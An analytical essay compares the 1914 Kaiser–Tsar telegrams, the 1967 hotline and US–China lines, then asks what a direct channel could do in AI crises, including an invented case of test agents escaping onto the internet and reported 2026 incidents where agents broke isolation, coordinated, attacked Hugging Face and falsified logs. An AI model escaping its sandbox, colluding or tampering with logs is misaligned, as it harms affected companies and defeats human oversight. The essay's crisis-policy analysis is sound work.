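The telegraph of 1914, the hotline of 1967 and the US–China telephone lines all let leaders or ministers bypass their ambassadors, with very different results. The table compares eight exchanges. The second column gives the time from sending a message until the recipient answered or acted on it.

| Exchange | Time to answer | What the sender wanted | Could the recipient deliver it? | Could the recipient check the claim? | Effect |
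|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser to Tsar, 29 July 1914 | About 2 hours | No military measures while he mediated | Yes, against his ministers' advice | No, he could not see what Berlin told Vienna | General mobilisation stopped for less than a day |
| Tsar to Kaiser, 31 July 1914 | No direct answer | Trust in his word that his troops would not provoke | Only by losing time that the German war plan needed | No, it was a promise | None |
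| Kaiser to George V, 1 August 1914 | About 4 hours | A British guarantee of French neutrality | No, the Cabinet had never offered it | Yes, by asking Grey | The error came to light and the German army advanced |
| Johnson to Kosygin, 6 June 1967 | 7¾ hours | Support for a cease-fire with withdrawal | Yes, once the Politburo agreed | Yes, by watching the American vote | The offer lapsed |
| Johnson to Kosygin, 8 June 1967 | About 1 hour | Word to the proper parties that the aircraft were only investigating | Yes | Yes, Soviet ships could watch | Kosygin told Nasser |
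| Kosygin to Johnson, 10 June 1967 | 51 minutes | An end to the Israeli advance | Partly | Not the threat, and the news from Syria only in part | A calm reply, more pressure on Israel, and a fleet movement |
| Clinton to Jiang, May 1999 | About a week | A chance to apologise for the embassy bombing | Yes | Hardly | Jiang took the call on 14 May |
| Austin to Wei, February 2023 | No answer | A conversation about the balloon | Yes | Wei never heard one | China declined the call |

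Speed explains little of the difference. In 1914 the Tsar acted on the Kaiser's telegram nearly four times as fast as Kosygin answered Johnson's offer of 6 June 1967, yet Germany and Russia were at war within three days.

The exchange over the Liberty went best, and it combined a small request with a claim that the recipient could test. On 6 June, Johnson complained to Kosygin about the story that American aircraft had joined the Israeli attacks, and told him that the Soviets knew where the carriers were. The result was similar. According to Simon and Simon, Moscow then checked with its ships in the Mediterranean, which reported that American planes had not taken part. The accusation disappeared from the Soviet press. Kosygin never told Johnson about the inquiry, and Johnson complained about the story again on 7 June.

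The offer of 6 June failed even though Kosygin could have accepted it. Simon and Simon, who rely partly on Shevchenko's memoirs, write that Gromyko signed new instructions that day telling Fedorenko to accept a cease-fire with withdrawal or, failing that, a simple cease-fire. If this is right, Fedorenko did not exceed his orders, though American officials suspected he had, and Kosygin asked for withdrawal after his own foreign minister had authorised a cease-fire without it. The Tsar had noticed the same kind of contradiction on 29 July 1914, when the Kaiser sent a friendly telegram and the German ambassador delivered a warning.

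Eight exchanges are too few to establish a rule, and the Chinese cases show that a recipient may be unwilling to do what the sender wants even when it would be easy.

### Would a hotline have prevented war in 1914?

History News Network's *How Nicky and Willy could have prevented World War I* presents the telegrams as the outline of an agreement both rulers could have accepted. Some of the evidence supports this. Four of the ten telegrams crossed and two more probably did, so for much of the exchange the emperors were not answering each other. Bethmann weakened the Kaiser's Halt in Belgrade plan before he sent it to Vienna. Both emperors also changed military orders after reading a message. Nicholas stopped general mobilisation on 29 July, and Wilhelm kept his army out of Luxembourg for some hours on 1 August because of a mistaken report.

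A teletype link with operators at both ends would have helped with some of this. When the Kaiser read that Russia had decided on its measures "five days ago", he could have asked which measures the Tsar meant and received an answer within the hour. Nicholas might also have mentioned the order he had just withdrawn.

Crossed messages probably did less harm than CircleID suggests when it blames them for "mayhem". Even the telegram that stopped the Russian mobilisation had probably crossed with the Tsar's proposal to go to The Hague. None of the ten telegrams mentions the emperors' most useful idea, the Halt in Belgrade. It was the Kaiser's one concrete plan, and better equipment would not have made him propose it.

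Transmission took up only a small part of the delay. The Tsar sent his telegram of 30 July at 1:20 in the morning, and the Kaiser's reply left Berlin at 4:30 in the afternoon, St Petersburg time. Since an open telegram could arrive within the hour, the Kaiser and Bethmann accounted for about fourteen of those fifteen hours, including a night's sleep. Saving the other hour might have put the reply in the Tsar's hands while Sazonov was still arguing with him. But the Kaiser wrote that the Tsar alone would bear the responsibility for peace or war, and offered him nothing he could use against Sazonov. The Tsar had stopped the mobilisation order the night before for little more than that, so the reply might have led him to stop it again, but probably not for long.

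Austria-Hungary, whose refusal to stop the war against Serbia had caused the confrontation, was not part of the exchange. The Kaiser could reach Vienna directly, however. Žukas describes a telegram of 31 July in which Emperor Franz Joseph thanked the Kaiser for his mediation but said he saw no more room for diplomacy. Vienna had rejected Grey's proposal the day before, after Bethmann had relayed it in full and urged acceptance.

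Each emperor also faced pressure from the people around him when he had second thoughts. The generals and Sazonov changed the Tsar's mind back in less than a day. A 2014 opinion piece in the Qatari newspaper The Peninsula describes both rulers as "overwhelmed by competing views and the momentum of their governments". A hotline would have given the Tsar more messages from Wilhelm, but Sazonov would still have been able to argue with him in person.

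Even if the Tsar had held out against general mobilisation for two more days, Russia would still have been mobilising four districts against Austria-Hungary. Bethmann had warned on 29 July that merely continuing Russia's measures would force Germany to mobilise. Austria-Hungary decided on general mobilisation on 30 July, before it knew of Russia's. The German generals would still have been concerned about how many days they had left to defeat France.

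A hotline might therefore have delayed Russia's general mobilisation by a day or two. Diplomats could have used the time, but they would have had to persuade Vienna, which had just refused its only strong ally. A hotline would much more likely have postponed the war than prevented it.

### Why some messages were easier to believe

In his first telegram, the Kaiser assured the Tsar that he was using his utmost influence in Vienna, but a ruler who was secretly encouraging Austria-Hungary would have written the same thing. The Tsar could not know that Bethmann had just sent Vienna advice on how to present its war.

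The best evidence of the Tsar's own intentions was his countermand of 29 July. It set him against his foreign minister and his generals, and lost Russia time that they thought it could not spare. A ruler who had already decided on war would not have accepted this, so the countermand could have served as a credible signal to Berlin, but Wilhelm did not know about it.

The Tsar's solemn promise of 31 July reached Berlin, but it left a commitment problem because it held only while the talks lasted.

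Kosygin's opening message of 5 June may have been more calculated cheap talk. Simon and Simon suspect that the Politburo approved a text prepared before the war in order to gain time for the Arab states. The message lacked urgency and mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had been fighting for hours. They concede that Moscow may have been badly informed, which seems at least as likely on the first day of a war.

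The threat of 10 June is harder to classify. It was private, which on Fearon's account made it weaker than a public threat. But the Soviet Union had publicly broken off relations with Israel that morning, and wrongly dismissing a nuclear power's threat would have been far worse for Johnson than pressing Israel for a few hours. Johnson signaled his own resolve by moving the Sixth Fleet. This brought American ships closer to a possible fight, so it was better evidence of his resolve than a written counter-threat.

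Johnson did not need a costly signal to make his Liberty message credible. He wanted the Soviets to stay calm, and they wanted to know whether that was safe, so neither side would have gained from a lie.

### Other differences between the crises

Neither Johnson nor Kosygin could expect to be better off after a war between their countries, because both had nuclear weapons, whereas the German general staff of 1914 had a plan for winning. Nuclear weapons gave both men a strong reason to keep looking for a way out of the crisis, even though Kosygin still threatened force and Johnson still moved ships.

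In 1967 the superpowers were also patrons of the states that were fighting, while in 1914 Germany and Russia expected to fight each other. Each day of delay in 1914 put Germany at a greater disadvantage. A day's delay in 1967 could mean that a Soviet client lost territory and Moscow lost a good deal of prestige, but it did not make the Soviet Union itself less safe. The clients' war was also short. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) attributes the end of the crisis partly to the fact that Israel had finished capturing the Golan Heights and was ready to stop.

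In 1967 both superpowers mostly wanted to stay out of the war. Simon and Simon point out that even the historians who believe Moscow had planned to intervene accept that it began working for peace on 5 June to avoid a clash with the United States. These historians think it did so reluctantly and considered intervening again after Israel attacked Syria. Thompson told Davis that senior American officials later discussed whether they should have let the Israelis go on to Damascus, though nobody had suggested it during the crisis. In 1914 Austria-Hungary wanted a war with Serbia, and the German government was prepared to risk a larger one to support its ally.

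In 1967, the leaders could ask each other for a vote in the Security Council, which was a modest request. Accepting a resolution was also less humiliating than giving in to a rival. In 1914, Grey had to persuade three other governments to create a forum, and Germany's refusal was enough to prevent it.

Johnson also had Thompson, who knew Russian and the Soviet leaders, while the Kaiser had no comparable adviser when he misread the Tsar's telegram of 30 July. But even an adviser who understood the telegram would not have changed the Austrian government's mind.

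The most important difference was probably that waiting carried a greater military risk in 1914 than in 1967. This explains why the Tsar's promise failed even though it was probably sincere, and why Johnson could spend 45 minutes on his second reply of 10 June without putting the United States at a military disadvantage.

### What scholars of hotlines conclude

Miller, who edits *International Security*, thinks hotline messages can either calm a crisis or inflame it. He thinks Kosygin's threat intensified the crisis of 10 June, and he gives later examples of leaders using the line to apply pressure. During the India–Pakistan war of 1971, Henry Kissinger and Alexander Haig drafted a hotline message for President Nixon "to keep up the pressure", in Kissinger's words. President Carter said he had used the line after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan to send the toughest message of his presidency.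 Miller also warns that a dishonest government could use a hotline to deceive, and that speed can do harm when an ambiguous answer would let someone back down gracefully.

He still considers a hotline an "insurance policy" worth having, partly for a use that went untested in both 1914 and 1967. Schelling argued that leaders would also need a link to keep a war limited, or to end one that nobody had intended. But Miller cites a group of Harvard scholars who warned in 1983 that the existing line might not survive "any but the most limited nuclear exchange". The emperors' exchange also ended when the war began, apart from the Kaiser's confused last telegram.

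Miller mentions a less dramatic kind of line that may be more useful day to day. American and Russian air operations centres used one, sometimes ten or twelve times a day, to keep their aircraft apart over Syria. The two sides exchanged narrow facts about flights, and each had an interest in being accurate.

Simon and Simon (2020) argue in *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline* that a leader who uses the hotline invites the other leader to act for the moment as if they trusted each other. Speed cannot be the whole reason for the hotline's value, because leaders kept using it even though ordinary diplomatic communications were at least as fast by the late 1960s. The invitation can work if both leaders see the situation as a crisis, the messages stay private between them, and they do not already have a trusting relationship to rely on.

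The paper's second case is the Yom Kippur War of October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had come to trust each other at two summits, and 22 of their 30 messages that month went through ordinary channels. Brezhnev turned to the hotline on 23 October, after Israel ignored a cease-fire arranged by the superpowers. Nixon assured him that the United States would make the cease-fire hold, but the fighting went on. On 24 October Moscow threatened to intervene alone, and Washington raised the alert level of its forces. Brezhnev used the hotline again two days later, and wrote afterwards of a "crisis of confidence". The paper concludes that trust over a hotline does not last long when actions do not match words, and that an ally can cause the mismatch.

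Their explanation fits Kosygin's insistence that Johnson be at the machine on 5 June. It is harder to show that trust made Kosygin believe Johnson. When the Egyptian ambassador told him that American aircraft had joined the war, Kosygin disagreed because Johnson had given his word and Soviet intelligence had noticed nothing unusual. The intelligence would have been enough without Johnson's word.

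A 2014 Chatham House report that Miller quotes says that hotlines "only work if both sides trust the person on the other end" to want the crisis resolved. The two sides may also disagree about what a line is for, as the Pentagon and the Chinese defence ministry did in 2023. Taylor and Bean's *Close Calls* found several competing ideas of "communication" in how institutions talk about nuclear hotlines.

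### How much two cases can prove

The crises of 1914 and 1967 differed in so many ways that their outcomes cannot show what the channel contributed. Adding the Cuban missile crisis weakens the case for the channel. In 1914 Wilhelm II and Nicholas II had a fast direct channel but no nuclear weapons, and their countries went to war. Kennedy and Khrushchev avoided war in 1962 with nuclear weapons but no direct line, and Johnson and Kosygin avoided it in 1967 with both. In these three crises, peace is more closely associated with nuclear weapons than with good communications, although three cases are far too few to settle the question.

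Simon and Simon acknowledge in their 2020 article that they studied only crises the superpowers managed successfully. They defend this as a reasonable way to look for possible causes at an early stage of research. If a hotline exchange ended in nuclear war, few records or historians might survive. July 1914 partly fills this gap because it is a case of failure. It fits their finding about words and deeds, since the Kaiser's trust collapsed when he read about Russian measures he had not known about. But the two emperors were relatives who had corresponded for years, and their officials drafted or vetted much of what they sent, so the exchange does not meet two of the three conditions.

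The evidence from inside each crisis is stronger. For instance, the Tsar's countermand of 29 July is good evidence that a message changed a military decision.

The hotline's effect in 1967 is less clear. The superpowers would probably have stayed out of the war without it, because the American aircraft had already turned back on 8 June and Israel had its own reasons to stop fighting on 10 June. But Kosygin would have waited longer for an explanation on both days, while Soviet and American ships were in the Mediterranean.

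## What a direct channel could and could not do in a crisis over AI projects

Johnson's message about the Liberty worked because he knew where his aircraft were going and Kosygin's ships could check what he said. In a crisis over AI projects, the sender might not know the facts, and the recipient might have nothing to check the message against. Much would depend on whether a government feared something the other side's AI had already done or something it would soon be able to do. The two invented scenarios that follow use the United States and China, but the roles could be reversed.

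### An invented accident

A Chinese AI company is testing several hundred agents, programs that carry out long computer tasks without a person directing each step. Their job is to find weaknesses in a dummy network. One Friday an agent finds a way onto the open internet, and others follow. By Saturday they are inside the control system of an electricity company in Ohio, which they treat as part of the exercise. One of them opens the wrong switches, and two hundred thousand homes lose power for three hours.

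American engineers trace the traffic to servers in China. They see hundreds of intruders sharing passwords and deleting records, which looks like the work of a well-organised state. Some of the president's advisers think the blackout is a rehearsal for a war over Taiwan and want to respond in kind.

Washington asks Beijing whether it is responsible for the attack. The official on duty checks with the army and the security services, learns that neither ordered it, and says so. His answer is true, but Washington cannot rely on it, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing.

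He could send a much better message if the company had told him what happened. He could say when the test began, which internet addresses the agents were using, and when the company would shut them down, such as four o'clock. The Americans could look for those addresses in the electricity company's records and watch whether the traffic stopped at four. This would not prove that the break-in was an accident, because an attacker could also stop on time. But an attacker who sent such a message would be giving up his access and showing the victim where to look, so the Americans would have more reason to believe it.

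The official can send the second message only if the company has noticed and reported its agents' escape. The real incidents of 2026 suggest that this could take a long time. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) retells two of them from the published investigations. In July, during a test of hacking ability, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation found one another through a shared software store. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

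The other delay was longer and involved two countries. On 18 June an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September. In a case like that, the company may not have noticed, or may have noticed and told no one, and a faster line between governments would solve neither problem. If Beijing took a week to learn about the Ohio agents, as OpenAI took to learn about its own, a line faster than the 1967 hotline would save only minutes.

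The first explanation might also be wrong. According to VOA, the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Simon writes that the tampering investigators detected succeeded in only a small share of cases, but an official relying on such logs would have to allow for tampering. The investigators also warned that their automated tools might have overstated how well the agents coordinated. In Simon's other case, agents made about 17,000 edits to a dormant German programming wiki under more than 3,700 invented names. Investigators could not determine whether OpenAI had been training or testing the agents.

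An honest official should therefore send what he has early, say how sure he is of each part, and promise a correction at a fixed hour. Governments would have to agree on this in advance, or the recipient might take a later correction as proof of a lie. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a warning by Chris Meserole, an AI policy researcher, that if another state interpreted a military AI accident as aggression, it would be exceedingly difficult to calm the situation. The paper concludes that governments should set up ways of communicating before they deploy autonomous weapons.

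### An invented race for a decisive lead

In January, Chinese intelligence reports that an American company has a model that now does most of the company's research. The analysts predict that by summer the United States will have systems able to disable China's radar and missile command before anyone could respond. Part of the report is wrong, but nobody in Beijing knows which part.

Xi writes to the president to ask whether it is true. The president answers that the company is working on medicines and software, and that the United States does not want to disarm China. He would give the same answer if it did, and this time Chinese engineers have no list of addresses to look up. Satellites can photograph the data centres, but a data centre looks much the same from above whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

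Xi then asks for a halt, and the president offers to pause the work for sixty days. Even if the president means it, Xi has to consider what will happen on the sixty-first day, and whether another laboratory is secretly continuing in the meantime. The Tsar's solemn word in 1914 had a similar weakness. The president has doubts about Chinese promises too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

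Waiting seems dangerous to Beijing. Sabotaging the data centres in February might delay the American programme by a year, but by summer it might be too late. German generals reasoned similarly about Russian railways in 1914.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses the rivalry as a formula in which a state's security equals its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's multiplied by a number that measures how much the state minds being behind. The table shows the first state's security after a year if that number is 1, both states start with a capability of 10, and a year of racing adds 5 to a state's capability.

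| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| First state pauses | 0 | −5 |
| First state races | 5 | 0 |

Racing leaves the first state 5 points better off than pausing, whatever its rival does, and the same is true for the rival. Both therefore race, although they end up no more secure than if both had paused. A promise made over a direct channel does not change these payoffs.

The formula leaves out the possibility that racing ends in disaster for both states, for example if one loses control of a system it has built. Suppose each state that races adds an expected loss of 7 to both sides. A state then gains 5 by racing but loses 7, so it is better off pausing even if its rival races. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a model of two states that can race or pause to work out how large such losses must be before pausing is in their interest.

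A direct channel could affect that estimate of the cost. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that an American government project should plan for such a moment in as much detail as the Pentagon once planned for nuclear war. If the project paused over a dangerous capability, the United States should tell China that it had paused, ideally give verifiable evidence of the capability, and start work on a treaty. Evidence matters because a state that was ahead would also like its rival to believe the technology was too dangerous to build. In September 2026 a Chinese government spokesperson interpreted an American executive's call for a slowdown that way.

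### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

One well-known proposal assumes that a government in Beijing's position would not wait. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will disable any rival project that threatens to give its owner lasting dominance or that might escape its owner's control. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A government that expects rivals to wreck its project has little reason to rush it.

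They describe increasingly severe steps a state could take against a rival's project, beginning with spying. It could then use insiders or hackers to spoil a training run without being noticed, and later launch open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants. Missile strikes on data centres would come next, though the three think these are probably unnecessary. The last step would be wider hostilities. They argue that the threat is credible because such projects are hard to protect. A large underground data centre might take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and spies and hackers could still get in.

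They do not expect the standoff to stay safe without help. Each side should make clear what steps it would take and that it is ready to take them, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. States should build data centres far from cities and learn to tell dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. States could also use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections.

A direct channel could help with much of this. Xi could say exactly what he objects to, such as a training run above a certain size, so that the president would not have to guess whether China would tolerate any American AI work. Xi could ask about a particular building before attacking it, and the president could invite an inspector. If China attacked a cooling plant, Xi could write within minutes that it was the only target. Johnson's message about his aircraft also explained a military action that the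 Soviets could easily have misread, but his pilots were not attacking the Soviet Union.

The secret steps on the escalation ladder would undermine the channel. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang favour cyberattacks partly because training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which hides the sabotage. A government that had sabotaged a training run could not discuss it with its rival. The rival could not tell sabotage from bad luck, and might suspect sabotage where there was none. Warnings about accidents would also become less credible. Once governments were known to sabotage each other's AI projects, a leader told that "our agents have got into your data centre by mistake" could suspect that the message was a cover for sabotage.

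*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) sets out what this kind of deterrence requires. The forbidden activity must be clearly defined. The state making the threat must be able to see whether that activity is happening, and must have the means and the will to carry out the threat. Security at the AI projects would have to be good enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough for rival governments to see what the projects are doing. A direct channel would help mainly with defining the forbidden activity.

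*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that the threat restrains only people who already believe in it, and that there is always "someone who doesn't get the word". Company executives who never see the leaders' messages may be the ones who decide to start a training run. The paper also objects that the arrangement would be temporary, because better chips and algorithms would change what a rival could detect or destroy. It concedes that an unrestrained race would also increase the risk of escalation, so objections to the proposal are not in themselves arguments for racing.

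*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines the time limit with a mathematical model of two states that have agreed to hold back. Each is tempted to make a secret advance that would benefit it later, and how hard it is to deter that advance depends on how much time the other state has to respond. If spies took one month to discover a secret project that needed six months to produce a decisive lead, the two governments would have five months to use the direct channel. If discovery took six months and the lead took one, the first message about the project would arrive after the lead existed.

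### A draft treaty with a channel at an early stage

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, responded to the sabotage proposal with a blog post on what would have to change for deterrence to work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the post among differing views on the subject. Abecassis, Scher and two other colleagues later drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task.

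The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, slightly less than some well-known 2025 models used. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Anyone owning more than the equivalent of 16 high-end AI chips, worth about half a million dollars in 2025, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Inspectors would have continuing access to these facilities, at least at first.

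The four researchers would introduce all this in stages, with secure channels between senior officials in the second stage. This order makes sense because setting up a channel requires less trust than admitting inspectors, and officials could practise on small questions before they had to argue about large ones. With the full treaty in force, the president in the second scenario could answer a question about a suspicious building by citing an inspector's report.

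They admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, that inspections could leak secrets, and that new methods of building AI could make the limits less effective. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers the less ambitious question of how the United States might show its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. This also faces unsolved technical problems, because countries have no reliable way to prove to each other that their AI systems have particular properties. The paper suggests that commitments might be stronger if several countries agreed to them together than if one country made them alone.

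### Who tells the government

The accident scenario poses a more immediate problem for the incident channel agreed in September 2026. Companies in neither country give their governments the information the channel would need, as Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a newspaper column published the following month. Lee studies the Chinese economy at the Asia Society, and Hedlin researches AI policy.

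No American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents, and bills that would do so have stalled in Congress. The accord that six technology companies signed with the White House in September commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but not to telling a regulator by any deadline. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force is designing ways to report incidents but has no power to impose them. The main federal agency for testing AI models has a budget of $15 million a year. Its British counterpart has almost $90 million, although British developers released one notable model in 2025, compared with 59 from American developers.

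Some states and the European Union have set deadlines. The figures are from *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026).

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California law | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
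| New York law, in force from January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days |

A company can only report what it has noticed. If a five-day reporting limit had started when OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack, the deadline would have been 25 July, two weeks after the attack began. The European code also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. A channel between governments would benefit from the same rule.

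China has more authority over its companies but divides it among many offices. Zhang and colleagues describe official 2025 guidelines that sort generative AI incidents into ten types and four levels of severity. According to Lee and Hedlin, the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries and the economic planning commission all share oversight of AI. Some of these bodies lack technical staff, and many of the leading experts work in private institutes that cannot demand a company's records. In the accident scenario, the Chinese company might report at once to an office that does not know whom to tell next.

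### What should trigger a call

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, drew up eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs international attention and tried them on ten documented cases. An assessor applies them in order. The first two are whether AI helped to cause the incident and whether some rule excludes it, as many rules exclude military systems. Under the third, three kinds of incident go straight to escalation, even if nobody has yet come to harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a developer's loss of control over its system.

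For other incidents, the assessor asks whether several small cases share a cause and should count as one. The remaining criteria are the type and severity of the harm, its spread across borders, whether it can be reversed, and whether the incident was a near miss. The assessor then chooses one of three verdicts. "Escalate" means governments should coordinate a response, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international action is needed.

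The framework classified five of the ten cases as "escalate": a spying campaign that used AI, a flood of sexual deepfakes, psychological harm to chatbot users, a Russian influence operation, and an effort to fill AI training data with propaganda. It classified two as "alert": an exposed database on a platform for agents, and an agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work. It discarded the other three, which were an alleged poison plot with no confirmed AI involvement, a military targeting system, and a school shooting that an AI company had allegedly failed to warn the police about.

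It worked best on sudden, serious events. The deepfakes and the psychological harm were rated "escalate" only because the assessors grouped many minor cases together. Neither scored above three out of five in any single category of harm, so both ratings depended on the assessors' judgement about the combined effect. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other people might have decided differently, and that ten cases cannot represent every kind of risk.

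They also found that existing laws often apply only after harm has happened. Under California's law, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or damage to property. A foreign government would want to know much sooner. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal written before the two governments agreed on their channel, gives the theft and uncontrolled spread of model weights as an example of when American officials would need to reach Chinese experts quickly.

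Gomez and colleagues deliberately left out whether anyone intended the incident. Assessors rarely know this at first. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a government must report certain diseases whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. A rule like this would let the official in Beijing send his notice before anyone had worked out what the agents were doing. But the Americans would most want to know about intent, so he would need to follow up with whatever evidence he found.

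The spying campaign went straight to "escalate", but it would be an awkward subject for the US–China channel. The paper attributes it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, which used a coding tool made by the American company Anthropic, so an American official who reported it to Beijing would be making an accusation. The channel is better suited to incidents that neither government wanted. Military incidents might be the most dangerous of those, but the paper's framework discards them where existing rules exclude them.

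Under these criteria, the Hugging Face attack would have been classed as "escalate" immediately, as a loss of developer control, but only once somebody knew whose agents were involved. Gomez and colleagues call this problem "detection asymmetry". Developers hold almost all of the early evidence but have the least reason to report it, and the people who could judge the harm cannot see what caused it. Gomez and colleagues see this as a reason to make reporting mandatory.

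A low threshold would bring in more warnings, but it could also make the serious ones easier to miss. For constant harms, Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect a certain amount of fraud and act when it rises above a set level. Two governments that regularly find each other's hackers in their networks could treat intrusions the same way. Technical staff would exchange ordinary reports, and ministers or leaders would hear only about an unusual rise in intrusions or an attack on something vital.

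### Who answers, and what they can share

Someone with technical knowledge has to be on duty at both ends of the channel. Logogram says that a dedicated channel would be faster and more resilient than the existing leaders' and defence lines, with more expertise and better protocols. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a government prepare by imagining a specific emergency, such as an unreleased model copying itself onto rented computers, and then deciding who would notice, which agency would be in charge, and what legal power anyone would have to shut the computers down.

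In their small trial, joint action with other countries was among the most widely useful capabilities. The result is tentative, because they rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, with no more than two people rating each one. When they counted only measures that would stop a crisis outright, mobilizing government institutions dropped from near the top to almost nothing, and restricting the use of a dangerous model scored highest. Similarly, the agents in Ohio would keep running after a warning to Washington until the company or the electricity firm shut them out.

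Messages would need translating between English and Chinese, and engineers' terms would need explaining to politicians. A word like "agent" or "escape" could alarm a minister who had never seen an AI test. The hotline rule that each side writes in its own language would still help, but a form agreed in advance would help more. The form could have separate boxes for what happened, when, how sure the sender was, what the sender was doing about it, and when the next message would come. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends standard ways of describing incidents and near misses, with clear rules on who may see the information and when to pass it upwards.

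Governments could share some evidence quite safely. In the accident scenario, the Chinese official could send times, addresses and digital fingerprints of the files the agents left behind. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and two people can compare codes to confirm they have the same file without showing it to each other. The American engineers could confirm a match without describing the electricity company's defences. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) similarly describes nontechnical subjects as less risky to discuss, such as how each country manages risk and which AI capabilities should count as red lines.

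Evidence about a race would reveal much more. To convince Xi that an American model was harmless, the president might have to let Chinese experts examine it, and they could learn how to build one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that an AI system could inspect the site instead and report only whether it complied. They call the idea speculative, and both governments would first have to trust the inspecting system. The model in *Agreements Have a Clock* includes the resources monitoring uses but not the secrets it might reveal, which could matter more to governments.

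### Silence, threats and false reassurance

A caller may get no answer, as Austin found in 2023. If the channel carried text, the governments could let duty officers acknowledge messages without first asking a politician. They could also agree in advance that a substantive reply might take hours and that silence in the meantime was not an admission. They would still need a second route, such as the embassies, and regular tests to confirm that someone was monitoring the channel.

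Political quarrels are harder to plan for. Kimmel, a former American diplomat who thinks trust is low on both sides, writes in *how trump and xi can do ai safety* that earlier talks on the subject turned into airings of grievances or stopped because of unrelated disputes. In Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump told Xi that there would be no trouble between them while both stayed in power, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. That leaves open what will happen once one of them leaves office. Some Chinese and American researchers would begin where the two governments' interests conflict least. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at a Beijing university, recommends starting with misuse by groups outside both governments, including AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the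 easiest step was to discuss how each country sees the risks.

A more basic objection is that a channel can carry threats and lies as easily as warnings. Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action, and Johnson used it to pass on an Israeli assurance that turned out to be wrong. In an AI race, the American president might use a friendly message to keep Xi waiting until it was too late to act. A government that relied on such messages might be worse off than one that had no channel and stayed suspicious.

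A direct channel can carry threats, but leaders can also send threats by other means, and the channel at least lets the recipient ask what a threat is about. Johnson learned from Kosygin's messages that Moscow was worried about Damascus. The governments could also restrict the incident channel to reports of facts and send demands through the leaders' telephone line. Technical staff could then keep exchanging addresses and times while their superiors argued. If the two militaries agreed to include autonomous weapons, the same staff could also report faults in those weapons.

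The reply to the danger of lies is weaker. A government that lies over a channel loses the use of it, because nobody will believe its next message. This is a good reason to be honest about escaped agents, since each side expects to need the other's trust when the next accident happens. But it would matter little to a government that expects a decisive lead by summer, because after that it would no longer need its rival's trust. In the second scenario, Xi would therefore be right to want inspectors as well as the president's word.
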